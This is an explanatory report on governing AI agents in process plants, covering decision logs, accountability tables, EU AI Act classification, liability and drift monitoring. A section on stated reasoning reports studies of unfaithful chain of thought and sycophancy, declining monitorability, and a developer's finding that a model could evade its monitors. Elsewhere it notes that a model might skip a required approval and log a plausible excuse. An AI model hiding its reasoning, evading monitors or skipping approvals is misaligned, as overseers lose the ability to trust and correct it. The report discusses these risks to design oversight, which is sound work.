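CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps under an identity that no person or ordinary machine shares. The log entry below applies this to the agent's last reduction in steam before the incoming gas became richer. All its values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 02:14:05, plant clock |
| Agent identity and version | SWEET-01; model version 3.2; operating limits version 7 |
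| Inputs | Steam 19.4 t/h; amine circulation 285 m³/h; hydrogen sulphide in treated gas 2.1 ppm, measured at 02:14:00; hydrogen sulphide in incoming gas 6.0 percent, laboratory sample from 22:00 on 8 March |
| Proposed action | Lower steam from 19.4 to 19.0 t/h |
| Limit checks | Baseline 20.0 t/h; allowed range 19.0 to 21.0 t/h; request accepted at 5.0 percent below baseline |
| Approver | None required for this action; process safety engineer approved the limits on 12 January; operator B set the baseline at 22:10 and is supervising |
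| Action taken | Basic control system wrote 19.0 t/h at 02:14:06; flow meter confirmed 19.0 t/h at 02:14:40 |
| Plant response | Hydrogen sulphide in treated gas 2.2 ppm at 02:20; alarm at 3.5 ppm, 02:31; safety system closed the gas outlet at 8.0 ppm, 02:39 |

The basic control system and the historian should write this record and later add the plant's response, because an agent that writes its own log can also make mistakes in it. Auditors can work from a copy. CISA prefers to send data out of the plant network in one direction, so that auditors can read the records but neither they nor an intruder can use the connection to reach the controls.

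An investigator can tell from the entry that the agent, running model version 3.2, made the cut, not operator B. The request was within the limits, the limit check worked, and the steam flow followed the command. The agent was also using a figure for the incoming gas that was more than four hours old. That may be the most useful fact in the record, and the investigator would not know it if the log had stored the value without the sample time.

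Other questions need evidence from outside the log. The logged analyser reading may differ from the true concentration, so the investigator should compare it with the reading from the safety system's own analyser. The investigator cannot tell from the log whether operator B noticed or understood the alarm. The log is also not enough to establish that the cut caused the shutdown, because gas this rich might have tripped the unit even at the baseline flows. Simulating the same incoming gas with both flows at baseline would help to settle that.

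The entry also doesn't record why the agent chose 19.0 t/h. If a control agent always responds the same way to the same inputs, investigators can find part of the reason by experiment. They load version 3.2, feed it the recorded inputs and confirm that it makes the same cut. Then they change one input, say the incoming hydrogen sulphide from 6 to 9 percent, and run it again. If the agent no longer cuts steam, the cut depended on the old sample. If it still cuts steam, a fresh sample would not have prevented the cut, and the fault lies in what the agent learned. This method works only if the plant has kept the model and everything it used, including any earlier readings held in its memory.

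In the Swedish kiln simulation, the agents did nothing about a drifting sensor. A log that records only actions would be nearly useless for investigating that failure. The log should therefore record the agent's inputs and output at every decision interval, including those when it leaves the flows unchanged. Engineers can also use these records to look for drift.

Language-model agents need longer log entries that include the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, each tool call with its result, and the text it produced, because a second run may produce different results. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets a minimum of four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state from start to termination, its activity, its decisions and escalations, and every interaction with a person.

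The paper illustrates the idea with an office email agent and does not present it as an empirical test. In the sample log, a person must approve an email once the agent has generated it, and a language model judges whether that condition has been met. This is tolerable for email, but in a plant, ordinary code should decide whether an action needs approval, because a language model could mistakenly skip the approval and log a plausible reason for doing so.

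The approver field is also reliable only if people know when they are making a decision. In a 2025 paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Alessio Faccia of the University of Dubai compared language models that people prompted step by step with agents that set their own task priorities. He looked at uses in the energy industry, including drafting compliance documents, summarising anomalies and preparing an initial response to incidents, and classified the outputs by traceability, reproducibility and risk of fabrication.

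Faccia reports that users in energy-sector trials were unclear about when a model had switched from helping them write to recommending a decision on its own. This spread responsibility among several people and made decisions harder to trace. His summary of the trials doesn't include the number of users or how often they were confused. For example, an engineer might ask for a summary of vibration readings and get one that ends with the statement that the pump can run until the next planned outage. If she forwards the text, the log may contain no record of a decision. Labelling every output as an observation or a recommendation, on the screen and in the log, would at least make the switch to recommending visible.

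### Whether stated reasoning explains an action

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A language-model agent's chain of thought could provide the explanation missing from the gas-sweetening log, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the factors that actually influenced the output.

Researchers commonly test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

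Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint in 41,832 runs. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. Young set out to extend an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025), who used the same types of hint and found faithfulness of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

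The rate was relatively low, 53.9 percent, for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer that somebody favours. Such hints are common in plants. Suppose a supervisor writes in a work order that he suspects a pump's bearing, and a maintenance agent then recommends replacing it, with half a page on vibration as support. If the agent merely followed the supervisor, the engineer who has to approve the job will mistake its recommendation for a second, independent opinion.

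Where the product stores the reasoning matters too. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A log that keeps only the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgements. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Only ten of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index offer detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six more show summarised reasoning without detailed traces.

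Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from diagnosing a compressor, and other research is more encouraging about difficult tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what the model writes next, also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that models decide on an answer before they write any reasoning.

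These results are compatible if models use written steps as working memory for hard problems but don't rely on the steps they write for easy ones. But a plant's engineers cannot assume that its tasks are hard enough for the agent to need the steps it writes. They can run the hint test by giving the agent the same vibration data with and without the supervisor's remark. If the recommendation changes and the reasoning never mentions the remark, they know not to treat that reasoning as an explanation.

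Even incomplete reasoning can help reveal that something is wrong. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone reading the reasoning can detect behaviour that matters, and it can decline from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

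OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding rests largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model can behave better on average while its failures become harder to find. That may not be an improvement for a hazardous plant, whose safety depends heavily on catching rare failures.

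Model reasoning may become even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation without written steps. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

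A plant should still store whatever reasoning its agent produces, but file it with the agent's outputs instead of treating it as the cause of an action. A mention of bypassing a check is a good reason to investigate, but the engineer still has to look at the readings and tool calls when the reasoning sounds careful. Because a supplier can replace the underlying model in a routine update, the contract should require the supplier to report monitorability results for the new version before the plant installs it.

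## Accountability: who must do what, and who answers for harm

The log in the gas-sweetening example shows that the agent, not operator B, made the last cut in steam, but it does not show who should have prevented the shutdown. Operator B was supervising, a process safety engineer had approved the limits, and a supplier had trained the model only on data from gas with less hydrogen sulphide than the plant later received. Unless someone divided the duties beforehand, each can blame the others.

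### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, such as testing an update, and people can share or delegate it. Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, which includes explaining what went wrong and making sure someone corrects it. One named person should hold it, because people who share it tend to assume somebody else is watching. Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, such as compensation or a fine. It comes from statute and contract, so a company cannot remove it by drawing up its own chart of duties.

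Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people or companies after the same accident. Suppose an integrator installs an update without testing it, and a technician then inhales hydrogen sulphide. The integrator was responsible for the test. The plant's engineering manager, who accepted the update, was accountable for the result. The company that runs the plant may be liable under safety law, and the company that made the agent may be liable under product law.

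Six parties matter for most industrial agents: the model developer, the system integrator that connects the model to the control system, the plant operator, the control-room operator it employs, the auditor and the regulator. One company can have several of these roles. At Fadhili, Yokogawa supplied both the agents and the control system.

### A responsibility table for the gas-sweetening agent

| Duty | Who carries it out | Who is accountable | What others must provide |
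|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the operating limits | The process safety engineer chooses them; the integrator programs them into the basic control system | Site manager | The model developer discloses the range of its training data; the auditor tests the limits |
| Updating the model | The model developer builds and tests the new version; the integrator installs it | Engineering manager, who may refuse it | The model developer lists every change; shift supervisors brief the control room |
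| Giving approvals | The control-room operator sets the baseline flows; the process safety engineer approves any wider limits | Operations manager | The integrator blocks any change that lacks a recorded approval |
| Disabling the agent | The control-room operator, at any time and without asking permission | Operations manager | The integrator supplies the switch and the fallback controller |
| Reporting incidents | The control-room operator records the event; the safety manager reports it to the regulator and the supplier | Site manager | The model developer investigates and warns its other customers |

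Everyone in the accountability column works for the plant operator, which controls the hazard and carries the legal duty for it. The suppliers have tasks, but the operator can usually enforce them only through its contracts. The auditor and the regulator make no operating decisions, because they would then have to judge their own work.

The control-room operator is responsible for several tasks in the table but accountable for none of them. Operator B can set a baseline and disable the agent, but did not choose the model, the limits or the number of other units to watch during the shift. If B ignores an alarm, B may have to answer for failing at that task, but the operations manager still has to explain why the plant depended on one person's response.

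The table only works if the equipment enforces it. If the supplier's server can install a new model overnight, the engineering manager has no way to exercise the right to refuse updates. The plant should therefore block remote installation until the manager has approved the new version.

### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a voluntary scheme for allocating such duties, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It starts from the position that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

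IMDA divides the work inside the organisation among four groups. Senior decision-makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly try to break them. Users follow the usage policy, attend training and report problems promptly.

Outside the organisation, the framework covers model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers, and system providers that assemble the agent. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts. If a gap remains, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment still meets its risk tolerance, or reduce what the agent may do. This advice is useful for a plant that can't persuade a large model developer to change its standard terms, because the plant can still give the agent less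 access.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The record should show whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. That person should not be able to give the agent more authority than they have, so a technician who is not allowed to change a setpoint could not get around the rule by asking an agent to do it. In a hazardous plant, the identity should lead to a named person, since neither another agent nor a department can explain a decision to an investigator.

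The framework fits maintenance and planning agents better than control agents, because IMDA focuses on agents built on generative models. Its example of how to divide responsibility within an organisation comes from the accounting firm PwC, whose agents draft reports. The owner of the use case answers for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve each draft. This arrangement has no process safety engineer, so a plant that copied it would need to add one. The plant would also have to decide whether its control-room operators are simply "users".

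### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns part of this division into law. Most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The classification depends on where and for what purpose a company uses the agent.

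An industrial agent can count as high-risk in two main ways. The first is if it is a safety component used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, heating or water. The second is if it is a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment).

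Both routes use the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined in July. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

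A supplier can influence the outcome of the purpose test through its manuals and sales material, but it has less influence over the failure test, which depends on the hazard and how much the agent affects it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas boiler only to save energy. Such software has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if, given the boiler's design, its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion.

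The Commission's draft is narrower for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU Commission publishes list identifying critical entities for key sectors*. A designated company need not tell its supplier about its status, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. If it does neither, the supplier may not know that its agent is high-risk.

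The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and quotes the older definition of a safety component. The final guidelines may differ.

### Machinery after the Omnibus

The product route has worked differently for machinery since the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. An agent can still be high-risk as a safety component of a machine, but most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

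The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A model that keeps learning in service clearly fits those words, but it is less clear whether one that the supplier freezes after training does. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a machine's learned safety component may therefore need third-party assessment while the AI-specific requirements, such as those on records and incident reporting, do not yet apply.

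### Three agents under the test

An agent that optimises steam flow, like the one in the gas-sweetening example, is intended to save energy and has no safety function, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. In this unit, the separate safety system would still close the gas outlet. The Commission's closest infrastructure example, a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines, suggests that such an agent is not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald lists that tool as outside the high-risk category when existing safety systems still work independently.

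There is a reasonable argument that the example agent is high-risk. In its guidance on products, the European Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and counts drift and incorrect outputs as failures. An optimiser that drives the unit to its trip point more often raises the accident rate, even if the trip works as designed. Still, the example agent is probably not high-risk, though a similar agent in a plant without an independent trip probably would be. The machinery route is unlikely to apply, because the agent optimises a whole process and is not a safety component of a particular pump.

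An agent that can trip a gas supply when it detects danger is a much clearer case, because its purpose is to prevent harm and that makes it a safety component. It is high-risk by the infrastructure route if a designated critical entity uses it to supply gas. Governments can designate gas treatment plants, so a sweetening unit in the EU could qualify. If a company has no designation, the same software falls outside the infrastructure route even when the gas is equally toxic. The product route might still apply, for example if the agent is a safety component of a compressor.

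Under the Commission's draft, an agent that only prepares work permits for a person to sign is probably not high-risk. The draft excludes systems that are merely supportive, informational or organisational, and the agent's mistakes are dangerous only if the human check also fails. A permit authorises hazardous work, such as welding near a gas line, and lists the valves that someone must close first. If the agent leaves out a valve and the person issuing the permit signs it anyway, a welder could die. If the agent issues permits itself or confirms that the valves are closed, it performs a protective function, and the exclusion no longer applies. In either case, the agent is not part of a machine unless its supplier connects it to one.

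Permit and maintenance agents can also count as high-risk under the Act's employment rules, which cover systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that picks the nearest qualified technician is probably not covered, but one that gives difficult jobs to people with good performance records may be.

### Chemical plants and mines

The AI Act's infrastructure list doesn't include chemical plants or mines. The resilience directive doesn't fill this gap, because the 11 sectors that Sharma and Pursiainen list from it also leave out chemicals and mining. Oil refineries can be critical entities as part of the energy sector, but the AI Act's list includes gas but not oil. If Fadhili and Yokkaichi were in the EU, an agent at a plant like Fadhili could be high-risk under the infrastructure list, but one on a column like Yokkaichi's could not.

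Chemical plants can still come under the Act through the equipment they use. The product laws in the Act's scope include those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A learned system that shuts down a reactor vessel when the pressure is too high could be a safety component of pressure equipment. Unlike machinery, pressure equipment remains directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Mining vehicles and other mining machines fall under the Machinery Regulation, so an agent that performs a safety function in one of them could also be high-risk.

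An agent outside the high-risk category is still subject to ordinary safety law. The Seveso III Directive, the EU's main law on major chemical accidents, applies to sites that hold large enough quantities of dangerous substances. Site operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and must be able to prove to the authorities that they have done so. The directive excludes most mineral extraction, for which the EU has separate rules on worker safety. None of these laws requires agents to keep logs as the AI Act does, but a plant operator would struggle to prove that an agent without logs was under control.

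### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides most duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For an industrial agent, the provider could be the model developer or the integrator. The deployer, usually the plant operator, uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own plant is both provider and deployer.

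| Duty for a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Build in automatic logging; keep technical documentation for ten years, and any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
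| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor operation according to the instructions; suspend use and notify the provider and authority if it presents a risk |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the authority within 15 days at the latest, with shorter deadlines for the gravest | Inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority |

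The deadline is ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, but it requires a design that people can oversee. Such a design doesn't ensure that the people assigned to oversee the system are able to do so.

Six months is a short time to keep logs in a process plant. A sensor may drift for longer than that before anyone notices, and by then the deployer could lawfully have deleted the logs from when the drift began. A sensible deployer would keep logs at least until the next full inspection of the equipment.

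A plant operator can unintentionally become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if engineers connect a warning tool to a shut-off valve so that the tool can cut off the gas supply, the plant may take on all the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amended rules, the original provider must then give the plant documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Buyers should check for such a clause before planning a new use.

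The Act also requires the provider to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and tools, specifying what information and technical access the provider will receive. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaking this rule. The plant, as deployer, is not a party to that agreement, so it still needs its own contract to obtain the same information.

Gardhouse and her co-authors doubt that the Act's division of duties suits agents. That division assumes that a system's boundaries are clear when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. They argue that agents worsen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure by the provider does not solve fragmented responsibility. The criticism applies most strongly to a language-model agent with access to many company systems.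 A control agent that can adjust two flows by 5 percent has clearer boundaries, although its risks still change when the incoming gas changes.

In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk by the infrastructure route and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk by the product route, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission must publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which leaves infrastructure companies only three months to use it before the duties apply.

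Many agents already in service may be exempt from the rules for years. The Act applies to systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can sell more under the same exemption as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear how this applies to control agents, since a supplier may train one separately for each plant, and retraining might count as a significant change. The exemption also gives companies a reason to postpone improvements that would bring an old agent under the Act.

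### Who pays when an agent injures someone

The AI Act sets duties and penalties but gives an injured worker no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides that right, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

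The directive addresses some of the difficulties with agents. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update, as long as the product remains under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules give suppliers a reason to preserve model versions and logs.

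The directive does less for the plant operator, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the gas-sweetening agent caused a fire, an injured technician could claim against the agent's manufacturer, but the operator could not use the directive to recover the cost of its column or its lost production. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may cap the amount.

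### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Even a careful legal division of duties may not determine who gets the blame. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

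One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. The display contributed to this mistake, but it was easy to call it operator error.

A later road death closely fits her argument. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking away from the road, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had designed the job, and federal investigators also criticised the company for inadequate oversight of its drivers.

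Elish's cases show how blame can fall this way but not how often it does. Official inquiries sometimes reach the opposite conclusion. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

The main legal reply to Elish is that a company running a hazardous plant can't delegate its safety duty. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), Britain's House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant. The company argued that an independent contractor controlled the work, but the court held that the repair was part of the company's own undertaking, which it had a duty to conduct safely as far as was reasonably practicable. An agent that runs the plant's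 process every day would be at least as much a part of the company's undertaking as that repair was.

Under Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020, nobody can transfer a duty to another person, and several people can hold the same duty at once. Each must discharge it to the extent that they can influence and control the matter. If this rule were applied to an AI agent, the plant operator would keep its full duty, and a supplier would also answer for the parts of the agent that only the supplier can change.

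The reply shows that the company running a plant cannot escape liability by blaming operator B. But the company can still dismiss B, and investigators can still end their inquiry at the last human action. Workers also have their own legal duties. IMDA risks adding to the problem by describing the people who oversee agents as accountable alongside their organisation. The responsibility table gives B some protection because it records, before an accident, which decisions B could make and which ones other people had already made.

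### Autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia

Mining companies in Western Australia have run driverless haul trucks for more than a decade, which provides practical evidence of how companies and regulators divide responsibility for autonomous machines. A central system assigns the trucks routes along mapped roads. The trucks follow these routes using satellite positioning, detect obstacles with sensors, and slow down or stop according to programmed rules. Most of this is rule-based automation, so the trucks are not agents in the sense used here, and they provide no evidence of how learned behaviour changes the risk.

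In 2015 Western Australia's mining regulator published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. Broadly, designers and suppliers have to make a system safe and explain its hazards and limits to the mine operator. The operator assesses the risks at its own site, controls who enters the autonomous area, trains its workers and manages changes. A supplier cannot do these jobs from a distance, because roads and traffic in a mine change constantly. A similar problem arises at a gas plant when the composition of its incoming gas changes.

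The regulator had already seen this part of the system fail. In August 2014, an autonomous truck turned across the path of an oncoming water cart, a vehicle that sprays roads to keep dust down. The cart's driver tried to avoid the truck, but the vehicles collided and the driver suffered minor injuries.

In its official 2015 incident report, the regulator looked beyond the driver's reaction. The truck was following the route its control system had assigned, but the driver did not know it was about to turn. The regulator found that the mine had inadequate procedures for managing changes when planning roads and assigning them in the control system. The truck detected the water cart and responded, but too late to prevent the collision at the speeds involved.

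This is a single case, and a serious injury or a criminal trial might have brought more pressure to blame an individual. But although the driver was the nearest human, he or she had little control over the truck, and the regulator looked further, to the company's procedures. It could do so because the planned and assigned routes were evidence of people's earlier decisions. A learned agent would make a similar inquiry harder, because some of its behaviour would come from training that nobody at the mine carried out.

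## Continuous monitoring and independent audit

Testing the driverless truck in Western Australia before delivery would not have revealed the weakness in how the mine managed changes to its roads. For the same reason, agents in process plants need checks that continue after installation. They also need checks by outsiders, because people who work with an agent every day can get used to its faults.

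### Who checks, and how often

Monitoring and audit depend on logging, which only stores the data. Periodic review comes between monitoring and audit, and in it the people who run the agent look back over several weeks for patterns. Logging, monitoring, periodic review, and audit differ in who does them, how often, and how independently.

| Activity | Who does it | How often | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
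| Logging | The basic control system and the historian | At every decision interval | The agent cannot write to the log or edit it |
| Monitoring | Software that raises alerts; operators and engineers who answer them | Continuously, with hourly checks for drift | The plant runs it, using measurements and code that the agent does not use |
| Periodic review | Process, control and maintenance engineers, with the supplier | Monthly, and after every serious alert | None needed |
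| Audit | Someone who knows both the process and machine learning | Yearly, and after every major change | The auditor did not choose or build the agent and does not report to the managers who run it |

These intervals are suggestions for a plant like the gas-sweetening unit. The law can require much less. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals to audit their compliance with its process safety rule at least every three years and to renew their hazard analysis every five. At least one auditor must know the process, but the rule does not require the auditor to be independent of it, so a plant's own engineer could do the audit. If a supplier updates a model every quarter, it could also release a dozen versions between two audits.

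Suppliers can do some of the auditing. CISA accepts proof of a supplier's regular security audits in place of audits by the plant. This is sensible for weaknesses in the supplier's own software, which the plant may not be able to inspect. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that outside companies' models and the services they host are difficult to audit. But a supplier has a commercial interest in the plant keeping the agent, so it should not be the only judge of how well the agent runs the process.

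### What changes after approval

An approved agent can become unsafe even if no one changes it. In a gas plant, amine degrades, heat exchangers foul and valves wear, so the same steam flow gradually removes less hydrogen sulphide than it did in the training data. ISACA notes that a model can produce confident but wrong recommendations when the plant no longer matches its training data.

The supplier can also change the model, perhaps to fix a fault that another customer reported. For a language-model agent, a change in its tools can matter just as much. If the maintenance database starts to report pressure in kilopascals instead of bar, for example, a normal reading of 6 bar reaches the unchanged model as 600. The company can change the plant too, for instance by connecting a new gas field whose gas contains more hydrogen sulphide.

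Freezing the model, so that the plant always runs the version it tested, prevents surprise updates and makes investigations easier. But the frozen model still has to work with ageing equipment, altered tools and new gas. IMDA adds that where several agents work together, changing one can affect the others. Freezing one agent therefore offers little protection if it takes its inputs from another that the supplier keeps updating.

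### The monitoring chain

Monitoring the gas-sweetening agent for drift takes six steps.

1. Measure. Every hour, the monitor reads the hydrogen sulphide content of the treated gas from an analyser that the agent does not use. It also reads the flows of gas, steam and amine.
2. Compare. Engineers have fitted a reference model to data from a period of good operation. It calculates how much hydrogen sulphide the treated gas should contain at those flows, and the monitor subtracts this prediction from the measurement.
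3. Alert. A fixed rule determines whether the errors are large or persistent enough to notify someone.
4. Triage. An engineer works out whether the cause is an instrument, the process or the agent, and how urgent it is.
5. Act. The plant recalibrates the instrument, narrows the operating limits, goes back to an earlier model version or disables the agent.
6. Review. Engineers check whether the alert came early enough and whether the response was right, and correct the monitor if necessary.

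The reference model covers only the process, so the plant should also monitor the agent's behaviour. One useful measure is the share of hours the agent spends at one of its operating limits. If that share rises from 5 percent to 60 percent in a month, the agent is pushing the process toward conditions the engineers did not expect, even if the treated gas is still within specification.

### Why the monitor needs its own measurements

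A fuel depot in England exploded in 2005 after several of these steps failed. The control room depended on automatic measurements much as an agent does, though no learned model was involved. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major hazard sites in England and Wales. Petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on the night of 10 December when the level gauge stuck at 03:05. The tank's three high-level alarms all took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling was also out of action. Petrol began to overflow by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

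The three alarms all relied on a single measurement, so they could all fail to catch an overfill at the same time. The pipeline's flow rate could in principle have provided an independent check, but the supervisors could not see it. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the rate rose. If all of that flow went into Tank 912, half an hour at the earlier rate would have added 275,000 litres, or almost 5 percent of the tank's capacity, while the display showed no change.

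According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the gauging system also let operators enter whether a tank should be filling or emptying, and could raise an alarm if the level did not change as expected. This function does not appear to have been working correctly for Tank 912 on the night of the accident, and operators had not been using it properly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it without recording the fault, so the operations manager did not know how unreliable it was.

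A monitor that uses the same analyser as the gas-sweetening agent can miss errors caused by that analyser. If the analyser reads 1 ppm too low, the agent can hold the displayed value at its 2 ppm target while the true value is 3 ppm, and the monitor will show the unit on target. Reported energy performance will improve because the unit is using less steam. If the 3.5 ppm alarm also uses that analyser, it will not sound until the true value reaches 4.5 ppm.

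The monitor could use the safety system's analyser to detect the difference, as long as data can flow only from the safety system to the monitor. Both analysers could still be wrong, for example if a technician calibrates them with the same mislabelled bottle of test gas. The plant can check both against an occasional laboratory sample.

### A drift detector for hourly errors

Slow drift is hard to detect because each hourly error may be small enough to be due to chance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the errors, so many small errors in one direction eventually cross a threshold. The version below follows *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control.

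First, the monitor standardises each error. If *e*ₜ is the error in hour *t*, *μ* is the average error in good operation and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely errors normally scatter, then

*y*ₜ = (*e*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*

It then updates two running sums, *U* for errors that are too high and *L* for errors that are too low. Both begin at zero.

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

*L*ₜ = max(0, *L*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ − *k*)

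Every hour, the monitor subtracts a small allowance, *k*, so that ordinary scatter does not build up. Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect, so *k* = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The monitor raises an alert when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*, here 5.

In this invented example, the reference model's error in good operation has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 ppm. The treated gas then starts to contain about 0.2 ppm more hydrogen sulphide than the model predicts.

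| Hour | Error (ppm) | Standardised error *y* | Running sum *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alert) |

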